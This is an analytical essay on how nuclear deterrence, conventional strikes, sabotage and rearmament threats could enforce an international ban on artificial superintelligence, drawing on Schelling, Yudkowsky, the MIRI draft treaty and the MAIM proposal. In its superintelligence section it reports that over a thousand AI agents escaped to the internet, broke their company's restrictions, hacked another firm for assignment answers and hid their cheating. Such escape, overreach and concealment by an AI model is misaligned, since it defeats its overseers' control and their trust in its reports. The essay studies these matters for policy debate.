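# Nuclear deterrence and the enforcement of a global technology ban

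## Deterrence and the problem of enforcing a ban

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of threatening another state with nuclear retaliation to keep it from doing something, usually attacking. Most of the large body of theory developed since 1945 concerns attacks across a border by armies or missiles. Enforcing a global technology ban is a different problem, because the ban prohibits states from developing a technology, not only from using it. Enforcement requires a way to deal with a state that develops the technology anyway. Here, that state is the violator, whether or not it signed the ban, and the state or coalition that threatens to act against it is the enforcer. The question is how far an enforcer can uphold a ban through threats when either side may be backed by nuclear weapons.

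### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means using a threat to persuade someone not to start something. Throughout the Cold War, the United States tried to deter a Soviet attack by promising to answer it with nuclear weapons. Compellence, a word the economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s, means using a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. President Kennedy did this in October 1962, when he used a naval blockade and the prospect of air strikes to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Schelling thought compellence was harder, because a government that gives in has to reverse course in public, usually by a deadline, while a government that is deterred does nothing and can claim it never meant to act.

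Deterrent threats can also be divided into punishment and denial. Punishment is a threat to impose harm after the forbidden act. France built its Cold War nuclear force to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union invaded, with no hope of stopping the Soviet army itself. Denial is a threat to make the forbidden act fail. Switzerland laid explosives in its own bridges and tunnels so that it could destroy the routes an invader would need. Punishment is useful only if it dissuades the target, since carrying it out afterward repairs nothing, while denial still obstructs a target that goes ahead.

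Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A missile submarine hidden in the Atlantic gives its owner that ability because it can survive an attack that destroys every airfield and silo. Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which two rivals both have this capability on a scale that would ruin the other's society, so neither can gain by striking first. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached this condition by the late 1960s. Extended deterrence is a threat made to protect someone else, such as the American promise to fight for West Germany with nuclear weapons if necessary. It raised lasting doubts, and Charles de Gaulle asked whether an American president would trade New York for Paris. He was questioning the threat's credibility, which is the degree to which the threatened party, or in this case the protected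 one, believes the threat is real.

A pre-emptive strike is meant to stop an enemy assault that is about to happen. The standard example is Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force on the ground in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A preventive strike is meant to stop a more distant danger, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Many international lawyers accept some right to strike first against an imminent assault, but most reject one against a distant danger. Bombing a laboratory that is working on a banned technology would nearly always be preventive.

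### Why a forbidden project is harder to deter than an invasion

In the classic case of deterrence, the defender waits, and the aggressor must make the first violent move by invading somebody else's land. A state that violates a technology ban can run the forbidden project on its own land, in buildings it owns, and the project may harm nobody while it runs. To stop it by force, the state upholding the ban has to cross a border and make the first violent move itself.

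Development also proceeds in small steps, with no clear boundary like a frontier, and no single step looks worth a war. An enforcer can declare a red line, a stated act that triggers the threatened response, but a patient violator can stop just short of it and keep improving whatever it doesn't cover. If work on the technology is already under way when governments agree to ban it, the enforcer would have to begin by telling people to stop what they are doing. That is compellence, which is harder than deterrence.

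A violator can also hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations of early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides haggled over on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley applies the lesson to a much more modest arrangement for AI than a ban, in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs (the computing jobs in which an AI system learns from data) and otherwise carry on. Data centers and their power supplies are physical and fairly visible, which makes monitoring easier. But the two countries must still settle whether they would detect a violation soon enough for the warning to be useful, and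 agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach.

Neither of two governments facing mutual assured destruction thinks a nuclear war would do it good, but a state that breaks a technology ban may expect to benefit enormously, and perhaps to benefit everyone else too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Any government that believes this has a motive to cheat. Daley makes a related argument that if a large enough lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state has little reason to accept even monitoring for mutual warning, since warning erodes its lead. The threat therefore has to work on governments that do not share the enforcer's view of the danger. A government that did share it would need much less deterring,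 although it might still race out of fear that another would get there first.

The last problem is timing. Kuwait regained its territory in 1991, when a coalition expelled Iraq seven months after the invasion, but no coalition can make a state forget how to build a technology. If the technology brings overwhelming military power, the enforcer may no longer be able to punish the violator once it is built. If the technology escapes its makers' control, punishing them achieves nothing. The threat of punishment may still discourage a state from starting the project, but if it fails, only action before completion helps, which pushes the enforcer toward denial and preventive strikes.

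A little arithmetic puts several of these difficulties together. Suppose a state expects to gain G from a forbidden act, and that the enforcer threatens a punishment costing C. Let p be the chance that the enforcer detects the act in time and q the chance that it then carries out the threat. Punishment deters a purely calculating state only if

p × q × C > G.

For an invasion, p is close to 1. If q is one half, the harm from the punishment has to be a little over twice what the invader hopes to gain. For a hidden project with p at 0.3 and the same q, the harm has to be nearly seven times the gain. These numbers are invented, and real governments do not calculate so neatly. Still, the inequality shows why an enforcer might be drawn to nuclear threats, which make C as large as anything can. But as C grows, the violator has more reason to doubt that the enforcer would carry out the threat, so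 q may fall.

### Superintelligence as the running case

The technology at issue here is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has announced building such a system, though the leading AI companies are openly working in that direction. (The Trump administration now says "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so an American official who talks about SI may mean nothing more than a chatbot.)

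People who want superintelligence banned mostly argue that nobody knows how to control it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a private capacity, called "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the present path, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Supporters also point to AI that has already escaped its restrictions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the public learned in July 2026 that more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the agents hacked another firm, Hugging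 Face, in search of answers to an assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. This is good evidence that present methods of control are unreliable, but weaker evidence that AI will cause extinction. To draw that further conclusion, supporters must also hold that control gets harder as systems get more capable, and that at some point a failure can no longer be reversed. Critics reject this step, and some regard talk of doom as another form of advertising for the industry. Others share the worry but hesitate to support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of a ban in Congress but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

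### Where the proposed ban stands

No ban on superintelligence is in force anywhere as of early December 2026. There is only a petition, a bill in the US Congress, and talks between the US and China.

The petition is the Statement on Superintelligence, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The statement has no legal force and does not deal with enforcement. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont cited it in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop construction of new data centers until Congress passes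 AI safeguards.

Sanders went further on 3 September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They released the text on 23 September. The Act would permanently forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause other advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

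The first definition sets a lower bar than "far more capable than humans", since matching people would be enough. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, the usual name for AI at about the human level, so the bar could be close to the level of products already on sale. The bill's wording seems somewhat stricter. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Both definitions depend on what a finished system can do, so a developer may not know whether a system meets them until it exists. For the temporary pause, the sponsors chose a compute threshold, which a regulator can check in advance. The pause covers systems whose training takes 10^25 or more computing operations.

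Under the Act, individuals could spend up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". American courts cannot impose these penalties on the Chinese or Russian government. The Act would make it US policy to address development outside US jurisdiction by seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. None of these measures is military. Writers outside Congress have gone further, with a draft treaty that provides for enforcement and a separate proposal for rival states to deter one another by threatening sabotage.

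Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Their objection reflects the enforcement problem for a state that complies, because its restraint may simply give other states the lead if nobody can stop them. The bill is unlikely to become law soon. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune in September gave it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. That same week, Trump repeated to the United Nations his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

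Trump's government has nonetheless been talking to China's. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House's account matches Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) on both points. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each government would have to tell the other. Before the next round, in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026), the arrangement involves no commitment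 to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he insisted that American laboratories must keep their technological lead. By the end of the month, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both keep to it strictly, it restricts only what armed forces may do with AI and leaves each country free to build whatever it likes. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

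## Four threats that could stand behind a ban

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban superintelligence, and one of them or another state kept building it. At least four threats could be used to enforce the ban, and they carry very different risks of nuclear war, though people who debate enforcement often speak as if there were only one.

Nuclear punishment is a threat to fire nuclear weapons at the violator for breaking the ban. A conventional strike is a threat to destroy the forbidden facility with ordinary bombs or missiles, even if the violator might retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sabotage is a threat to disrupt the project by methods short of open war, such as tampering with its software or cutting its power. Resumption is a threat by the other parties to restart the forbidden work, so that the violator gains no lead.

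| Threat | Who threatens | With what | Who might use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear punishment | A nuclear-armed enforcer | Nuclear weapons, aimed at the violator's cities or forces | The enforcer first, then the violator if it can |
| Conventional strike | An enforcer, alone or in a coalition | Bombs and missiles, aimed at the facility | The violator in retaliation, then the enforcer in reply |
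| Sabotage | Any rival, with or without a treaty | Spies, bribed insiders, cyberattacks | Nobody, unless sabotage grows into open attack |
| Resumption | The other parties to the ban | Their own revived projects | Nobody at first, though the new race may tempt either side to attack |

An enforcer's nuclear arsenal can help support a ban even when the enforcer threatens only a conventional strike. If the United States bombed a data center in a nuclear-armed country with conventional weapons, it would be relying on its own nuclear missiles to discourage that country from retaliating.

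### The TIME article

Hardly anyone proposes nuclear punishment for building AI. The person most often accused of it is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months. Yudkowsky replied in TIME that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and he wanted governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that the nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the danger from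 large training runs.

According to VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, Yudkowsky was calling on the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The story quotes his key sentences at length, and the only attack in them is an airstrike on a building.

The mistake is understandable because Yudkowsky wrote of running a risk of nuclear exchange without saying who would fire first. The only countries he mentioned in that sentence were the nuclear-armed allies enforcing the ban, so a quick reader could assume that they would launch first. In the same sentence, he ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. That is a claim about which disaster is worse, but next to a call for airstrikes it can look like a plan to cause a nuclear exchange.

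Yudkowsky later explained online that the allies should be ready to destroy the data center even if the country that owns it has nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate with them. He was asking the allies to accept the risk that the other side would start a nuclear exchange, and he saw no reason to give up the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He gave the example of a coalition of Britain, the United States and China facing a Russian project. If the three believed that the project might kill everyone, they would not let it continue even if they were certain that Russia would respond to its destruction with nuclear weapons, so they should tell Russia this well in advance. He blamed both world wars partly on governments that had failed to make clear what they would fight over.

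So Yudkowsky supports the conventional strike and rejects nuclear punishment. He did not say what the coalition should do after Russia had fired, though the word "exchange" suggests that the coalition would fire back. He conceded that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it never signed would be extraordinary, but offered Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent. He said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

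One of VICE's objections holds up even on the correct reading. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and each would treat an airstrike on a data center at home as the start of a war. The attacker may intend to use only conventional bombs, but the country under attack will have much influence over whether the war stays conventional. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but he thinks everyone will die otherwise. A government that puts the chance of that at one in a thousand will weigh the same strike very differently.

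### Enforcement in the MIRI draft treaty

MIRI staff have since written the conventional strike into a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the full text of a possible ban, with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others.

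The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the level at which the Sanders and Casar pause would begin. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and mid-sized companies, and most governments, could violate limits this low.

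Scher and colleagues also explain why a ban between two countries would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. They expect most states to join once they understand the danger, with security guarantees and access to approved computing as further incentives. States that hold out would face sanctions and visa bans. If these measures fail, the coalition would disrupt the holdout's project.

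Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a government that suspects another of cheating first raises its concern with that government. If the answer does not satisfy the first government, it takes the concern to the Executive Council. The tools available at that stage include a challenge inspection, in which inspectors go to a site that the accused state has not offered to show them.

A challenge inspection, however, requires consensus in the Council. In diplomacy, consensus normally means that no member objects, so unless the accused is excluded from the decision, either of the Council's two members, China and the United States, could veto an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Consensus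 suits a treaty that has to attract two superpowers, since neither is likely to give up control over who enters its laboratories. But it makes challenge inspections least dependable against the two countries with the most advanced AI. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's intelligence gathering on the other.

Article XII lets a party take "Protective Actions" to stop a state, whether or not it belongs to the agreement, when there is credible evidence that the state is working toward superintelligence. These actions range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military attacks on AI hardware. They are a last resort, and except in emergencies the party must first try gentler pressure, such as sanctions. The force must be proportionate and aimed at stopping the project, so a nuclear strike on a city would be very hard to justify. Other parties promise not to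 treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or take reprisals. The Council reviews the action afterwards.

The rule against reprisals could be valuable among states that keep their promises. A government that had already agreed that attacks on illegal data centers were legitimate could accept the loss of one in its territory without the humiliation of backing down. But the rule doesn't bind states that never joined, and a member that is secretly building superintelligence has already broken a more important promise. The rule therefore mostly restrains states that an attacker doesn't need to worry about. The review has a similar weakness. If the Council also reviews by consensus, its review of a US strike on a site in China would need both countries to agree.

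Article XV lets a state withdraw, but the state remains subject to Protective Actions if it then works toward superintelligence. This closes a gap in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a member leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. In practice, the draft is both a treaty among its members and a standing threat to all other states. Because the coalition claims the right to attack a state that works toward superintelligence whether or not it has joined, a state gives up nothing by joining that it could keep by staying out.

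### Sabotage without a treaty

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a way for rival states to restrain one another without a ban. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, introduces Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals preventively sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI.

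The argument is that if one state races ahead and loses control of its AI, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may become powerful enough to dominate everybody else. Other states lose in both cases, so they have a reason to step in before the project is finished. They can also do so, because a large AI project is much easier to disrupt than to protect. It relies on thousands of specialized chips, a lot of electricity and cooling, and a staff large enough to include somebody open to bribery or blackmail.

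Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions that starts with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly and nobody knows why. Above that are cyberattacks that the victim would notice, for example on a data center's cooling or on a nearby power plant. Near the top are physical attacks on data centers, which they think will probably be unnecessary, and beyond those a state might threaten assets that have nothing to do with AI. To keep the situation stable, they advise governments to tell one another what the steps are, to build data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow enough transparency that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

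The name can mislead because it is modeled on mutual assured destruction, which relies on punishment, whereas MAIM relies on denial. The damage from sabotage is supposed to stop at the project, so the target state loses months of work and some expensive equipment but can try again. This makes the threat much less frightening than nuclear retaliation but also much easier to carry out.

MAIM is not designed to enforce a ban either. It tolerates AI development in general and targets only a bid for dominance, which is much harder to define than a number of computing operations. Hendrycks and his co-authors reject a moratorium as a strategy. They argue that militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and that states would break it without verification and the threat of force. An advocate of a ban can accept the second argument and conclude that a ban needs both, which is roughly what the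 MIRI draft supplies.

It's also unclear how far MAIM is a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this description of how states will behave from the recommendation that they base their policy on it. China may be willing to sabotage an American bid for superintelligence, but it could still be unwise to rely on this to keep the world safe. The wording of the proposal also shifts. In the paper, states "may threaten to sabotage" a rival's project, while in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary posted on an online forum, they "may preventively sabotage" it. A threat that works makes sabotage unnecessary, so if states routinely wreck one another's data centers, deterrence is failing and they are relying on denial alone.

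MIRI's researchers are interested in sabotage but wary of it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four possible futures and rate each for several kinds of risk. They rate the risk of war as high if states hold AI back by threatening sabotage, and low if states coordinate a halt. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as middling under sabotage and low under a halt. In favor of sabotage, they note that it would slow AI development and needs little cooperation. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgments, and a coordinated halt looks peaceful partly because it assumes an agreement that sabotage doesn't require. A halt that had to be imposed on Russia might deserve a different rating.

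Barnett and Scher also point out that the scheme requires the leading AI projects to have security good enough to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing their work, yet poor enough for foreign governments to see what they are doing and interfere. That level of security may not exist, or may not last if it does. A company that improves its defenses against theft also makes itself harder to sabotage, and its government's rivals may then conclude that they must either bomb it or leave it alone.

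### A threat made by a competitor

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The paper discusses stopping a Chinese project to build human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), but not as a way to enforce a ban. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He does not predict when or whether AGI will arrive. He assumes that it is imminent or already exists, and asks what the United States and China would then do.

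One of Stokes's nine recommendations is a scenario exercise to test "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese AGI project. The exercise would practice making that decision, and the report's summary names no weapon or target. Press accounts went further: *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes to Stokes the sentence "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". One reader who searched the report for the sentence wrote online that it was not there, and called the coverage propaganda. The sentence is missing from the report's published summary and introduction. This does not show that anyone invented the quotation, since a summary leaves most things out, but it does make the summary's milder wording the safer guide to what Stokes recommends. He evidently does take military options seriously. According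 to press reports of an online event the following week, he urged American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify espionage or strikes on Chinese data centers. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, responded that such strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that launching them over what a data center might do in future would be reckless.

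Wilkins also quotes a passage saying that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage a leading rival's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Wilkins takes the laggard to be the United States, but the reasoning would apply equally to China, which is currently behind. An American planner who finds it persuasive should therefore expect Chinese planners to find it persuasive too.

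The rest of the summary shows how this differs from enforcing a ban. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to "reverse engineer or steal" AGI if China builds it first. A competitor wants to have the technology, or at least to prevent its rival from having it alone, whereas an enforcer of a ban would want to destroy it and keep no copy. Beijing might be unable to tell the two apart, because the same American aircraft could bomb the same building in either case. A government that has prepared to strike as a competitor will find it harder to persuade anyone that it is acting for humanity when it strikes as an enforcer.

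CNAS also gives a reason for such a competitor to hesitate. Stokes argues that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance", because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He describes China's approach to AGI as mixed and still developing. If he is right, waiting is less dangerous than MAIM assumes, and a war to stop a rival from finishing first is harder to justify.

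### Resuming the forbidden work

The fourth threat is that if one state breaks the ban, the others will stop observing it. Carrying out this threat requires no attack on anyone. Arms-control theorists examined the idea closely in the early 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were officially discussing general and complete disarmament.

Schelling examined the threat to rearm in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962). He argued that deterrence would outlast the weapons, contrary to the common assumption, because nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to make them. Disarmed states could still rearm, and each could deter the others from rearming by being ready to do the same. The main danger would be a surprise start to rearmament instead of a surprise attack. He thought disarmament would be stable if a head start of a few weeks brought little advantage. But if a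 state could use those weeks to build a handful of bombs and use them on everyone else's factories, each state would be tempted to start rearming at the first rumor. He therefore thought it might be safer for disarmed states to keep a capacity to rearm that was dispersed and difficult to destroy.

For a ban on superintelligence, this suggests preserving some of the capacity to resume the race. If the parties keep their chips in monitored data centers, they could resume quickly, but so could a violator that expelled the inspectors. If they destroy the chips, a violator has to start nearly from scratch, but so does everyone who wants to catch up with it. The most worrying case is that AI speeds up AI research, because a few months' head start could then grow into a lead that nobody can close, even if the other parties carry out their threat to resume.

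Fred Iklé, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had raised a more political difficulty in "After Detection – What?" (1961). American officials were giving a lot of thought to how they would detect Soviet cheating and very little to how they would respond. Iklé argued that a government tempted to cheat considers how the injured state will respond to the discovery, and whether the gains will outweigh that response. He didn't expect much from world opinion, since a violator can dispute the evidence and many people would rather believe the violator than face a new arms race. An injured democracy also has to persuade its own voters to pay for rearmament, which had proved hard in Britain. Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons in 1936 that if he had campaigned for rearmament against Germany a few years earlier, he would certainly have lost the election.

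Iklé also saw that a response may not deter cheating if it only restores the balance that would have existed without a treaty. A cheat could then expect to get ahead if it succeeded and only return to where it started if it failed. To deter, the response has to leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied.

His argument can be put into a simple formula. Let g be what the violator gains if it gets a decisive lead before anyone reacts. Let b be how much worse off it would be in a renewed race than under the ban. Let p be the chance that the others find out in time to catch up. The threat to resume deters a calculating state only if

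p × b > (1 − p) × g.

If p is 0.3, b has to be more than twice g. If the violator thinks a race would be no worse for it than the ban, b is zero, and the threat cannot deter it at any level of detection.

This threat is an odd way to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The ban's supporters believe a race may kill everyone, so in threatening to join one they would be threatening something they regard as potentially suicidal. A state that shares their fear would find this alarming, but it was not very likely to cheat anyway. If the violator expects superintelligence to go well, it would mainly see that its competitors had lost some time.

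### Whether shared fear would be enough

If every capable government did dread a race, perhaps nobody would need to threaten bombing or sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue for something close to this in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue against Americans who want a national project to build superintelligence before China does, but they accept two assumptions behind it. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

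From these assumptions they derive three dangers. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Anything strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be strong enough to destroy its makers if they lost control of it. Whoever did control it would have so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. A state could escape the first danger only if it could keep a huge project secret, or if its rivals didn't understand what it was doing or believed they could win the race themselves. Katzke and Futerman find none of these possibilities very reassuring. Their account of the attack also doesn't clearly separate the conventional strike from nuclear use. A rival might try to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, but it might conceivably use small nuclear weapons against the data centers and chip factories.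 Such a strike would be nuclear denial, which hardly anyone in the debate about a ban discusses.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back and races only because it suspects that the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does best by racing whatever the other does.

Suppose a government values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race by both at 1, and holding back while its rival races at 0. Let r be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4r on average, while racing is worth 3r + (1 − r), or 2r + 1. Holding back is better whenever r is above one half, so inspections that raise each side's confidence past that point are enough to sustain mutual restraint. If racing alone is instead worth 5, racing is worth 4r + 1 on average. This is always more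 than 4r, so no amount of confidence in the other side makes holding back the better choice.

In Katzke and Futerman's view, governments that understand the technology have values like those in the first case, because a government that races alone still risks being attacked by others and losing control. Such governments need verification, which they think is feasible because a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the ordinary economy. A government that can verify that its rivals are holding back has no wish to race, so nobody has to threaten it with force.

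The argument is strong against people who want to race because they think superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, since their premise applies to the other side too. It is a weaker guide to what governments will do, because it assumes that they have drawn the right conclusions. When Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence wins, he was describing a prize, and a leader who sees a prize may well prefer racing alone to mutual restraint.

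MIRI's researchers object to relying on shared fear. They expect some actors to believe wrongly that superintelligence would be good for them, and to build it even if they can verify that everyone else has stopped. One such actor may be enough to defeat a ban, so Scher and colleagues want a coalition able to suppress projects outside it, though they expect most states to join willingly.

Neither side has shown how many governments would hold out, or which ones. If the United States and China both fear the race, and the holdout is a small state with rented chips and no nuclear weapons, sanctions or cutting a power line may be enough to stop it. If the holdout is Russia, the coalition has to either bomb a nuclear power or let the project go on, which is the case Yudkowsky described.

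## Credibility: would the enforcer carry out the threat?

If Russia were the holdout, its government would have to guess whether the coalition would carry out its threat. Game theorists approach such questions by backward induction, starting with the last decision in a sequence and reasoning back to the first. Here the enforcer decides last, choosing whether to carry out its threat after the violator has broken the ban. If the violator can predict that choice, it knows whether breaking the ban is safe.

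### Why nuclear punishment is hard to believe

Suppose, for illustration, that the violator gains 10 from a violation and the enforcer loses 10. If the enforcer responded with a nuclear strike, the violator would lose 100, and the enforcer would lose another 50 through retaliation and other consequences. Once the violation has happened, the enforcer has lost 10 whatever it does, and firing would raise its losses to 60, so it would rather not fire. The violator foresees this and goes ahead with the violation.

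The argument rests on five premises:

1. The enforcer decides after the violation and is free to change its mind.
2. Punishment does not undo the violation.
3. Punishment is very costly to the enforcer.
4. The enforcer cares only about what happens from then on, and not about revenge or keeping its word.
5. The violator knows all this.

An enforcer can always back down unless it gives up that freedom beforehand, which it might try to do, for instance, by automating its response. Punishment almost by definition doesn't undo the violation, since an attack that destroyed the project would count as denial. The enforcer's reasons to back down are most obvious when the violator can fire back. Even against a state without nuclear weapons, the enforcer would kill a great many people who had nothing to do with the project and end a period of nuclear non-use that goes back to 1945.

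The premise about revenge is shakier, because a state that breaks a technology ban may not have hurt anyone yet. People do accept losses to punish those who have wronged them, and few Soviet planners would have risked Moscow on the assumption that an American president would stay calm after the destruction of New York. But a broken ban gives the enforcer much less to avenge, so a threat of nuclear punishment for building something is harder to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack.

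A violator can't be certain whether the enforcer would carry out its threat, and even a small chance that it would may be enough to deter. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the late 1960s, reckoned that a 5% chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians, though it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. But a small chance of punishment works best on states that don't want the technology very much. A government convinced that superintelligence would make it supreme might think the punishment only twice as bad as superintelligence is good. It would then break the ban unless it thought punishment more likely than not.

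Strategists have made versions of this argument since 1954. That January, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the United States would depend less on local defense and more on "massive retaliatory power", which meant nuclear weapons. William Kaufmann, a political scientist then at Princeton, replied that year in "The Requirements of Deterrence". According to Li's Columbia University thesis on Kaufmann's career, Kaufmann thought the enemy had to believe that the United States could act, that the harm from its action would outweigh what the enemy stood to gain, and that it really would act. He concluded that massive retaliation met none of these conditions. His evidence about intentions was the Korean War, which the United States had just fought for three years without using an atomic bomb, so the Soviet Union had little reason to expect anything different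 in the next small war.

Kaufmann wanted the United States to show that it would intervene with large conventional forces, as it had in Korea. He admitted that this was expensive, but later wrote that a hundred Koreas would be cheaper than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. In 1957, Henry Kissinger similarly complained that threatening to use strategic nuclear weapons created such a high risk of Armageddon that the threat was not credible (summarized in Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). He proposed preparing for limited nuclear war with smaller weapons. Kaufmann thought this would lead back to massive retaliation, because the United States would still need a larger nuclear threat to stop the Soviet Union from striking first. An enforcer that threatened a forbidden data center with one small nuclear weapon would have the same problem.

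No government has ever used nuclear weapons to punish another for developing a technology, so a ban on superintelligence would also start with a record like the one Kaufmann pointed to.

### Punishing for the sake of reputation

The usual reply is that if the enforcer does not punish one violator, others will expect the same treatment, so it may be worth accepting great harm now to preserve the ban. In "The Art of Commitment," a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarked that Americans hardly needed to tell the Russians they would fight if attacked, but went to great lengths to convince them that they would fight for other countries. He thought the United States had to respond in one place so that the Soviet Union would believe it would respond elsewhere. He also wrote that it was worth losing thirty thousand American dead in Korea to save face.

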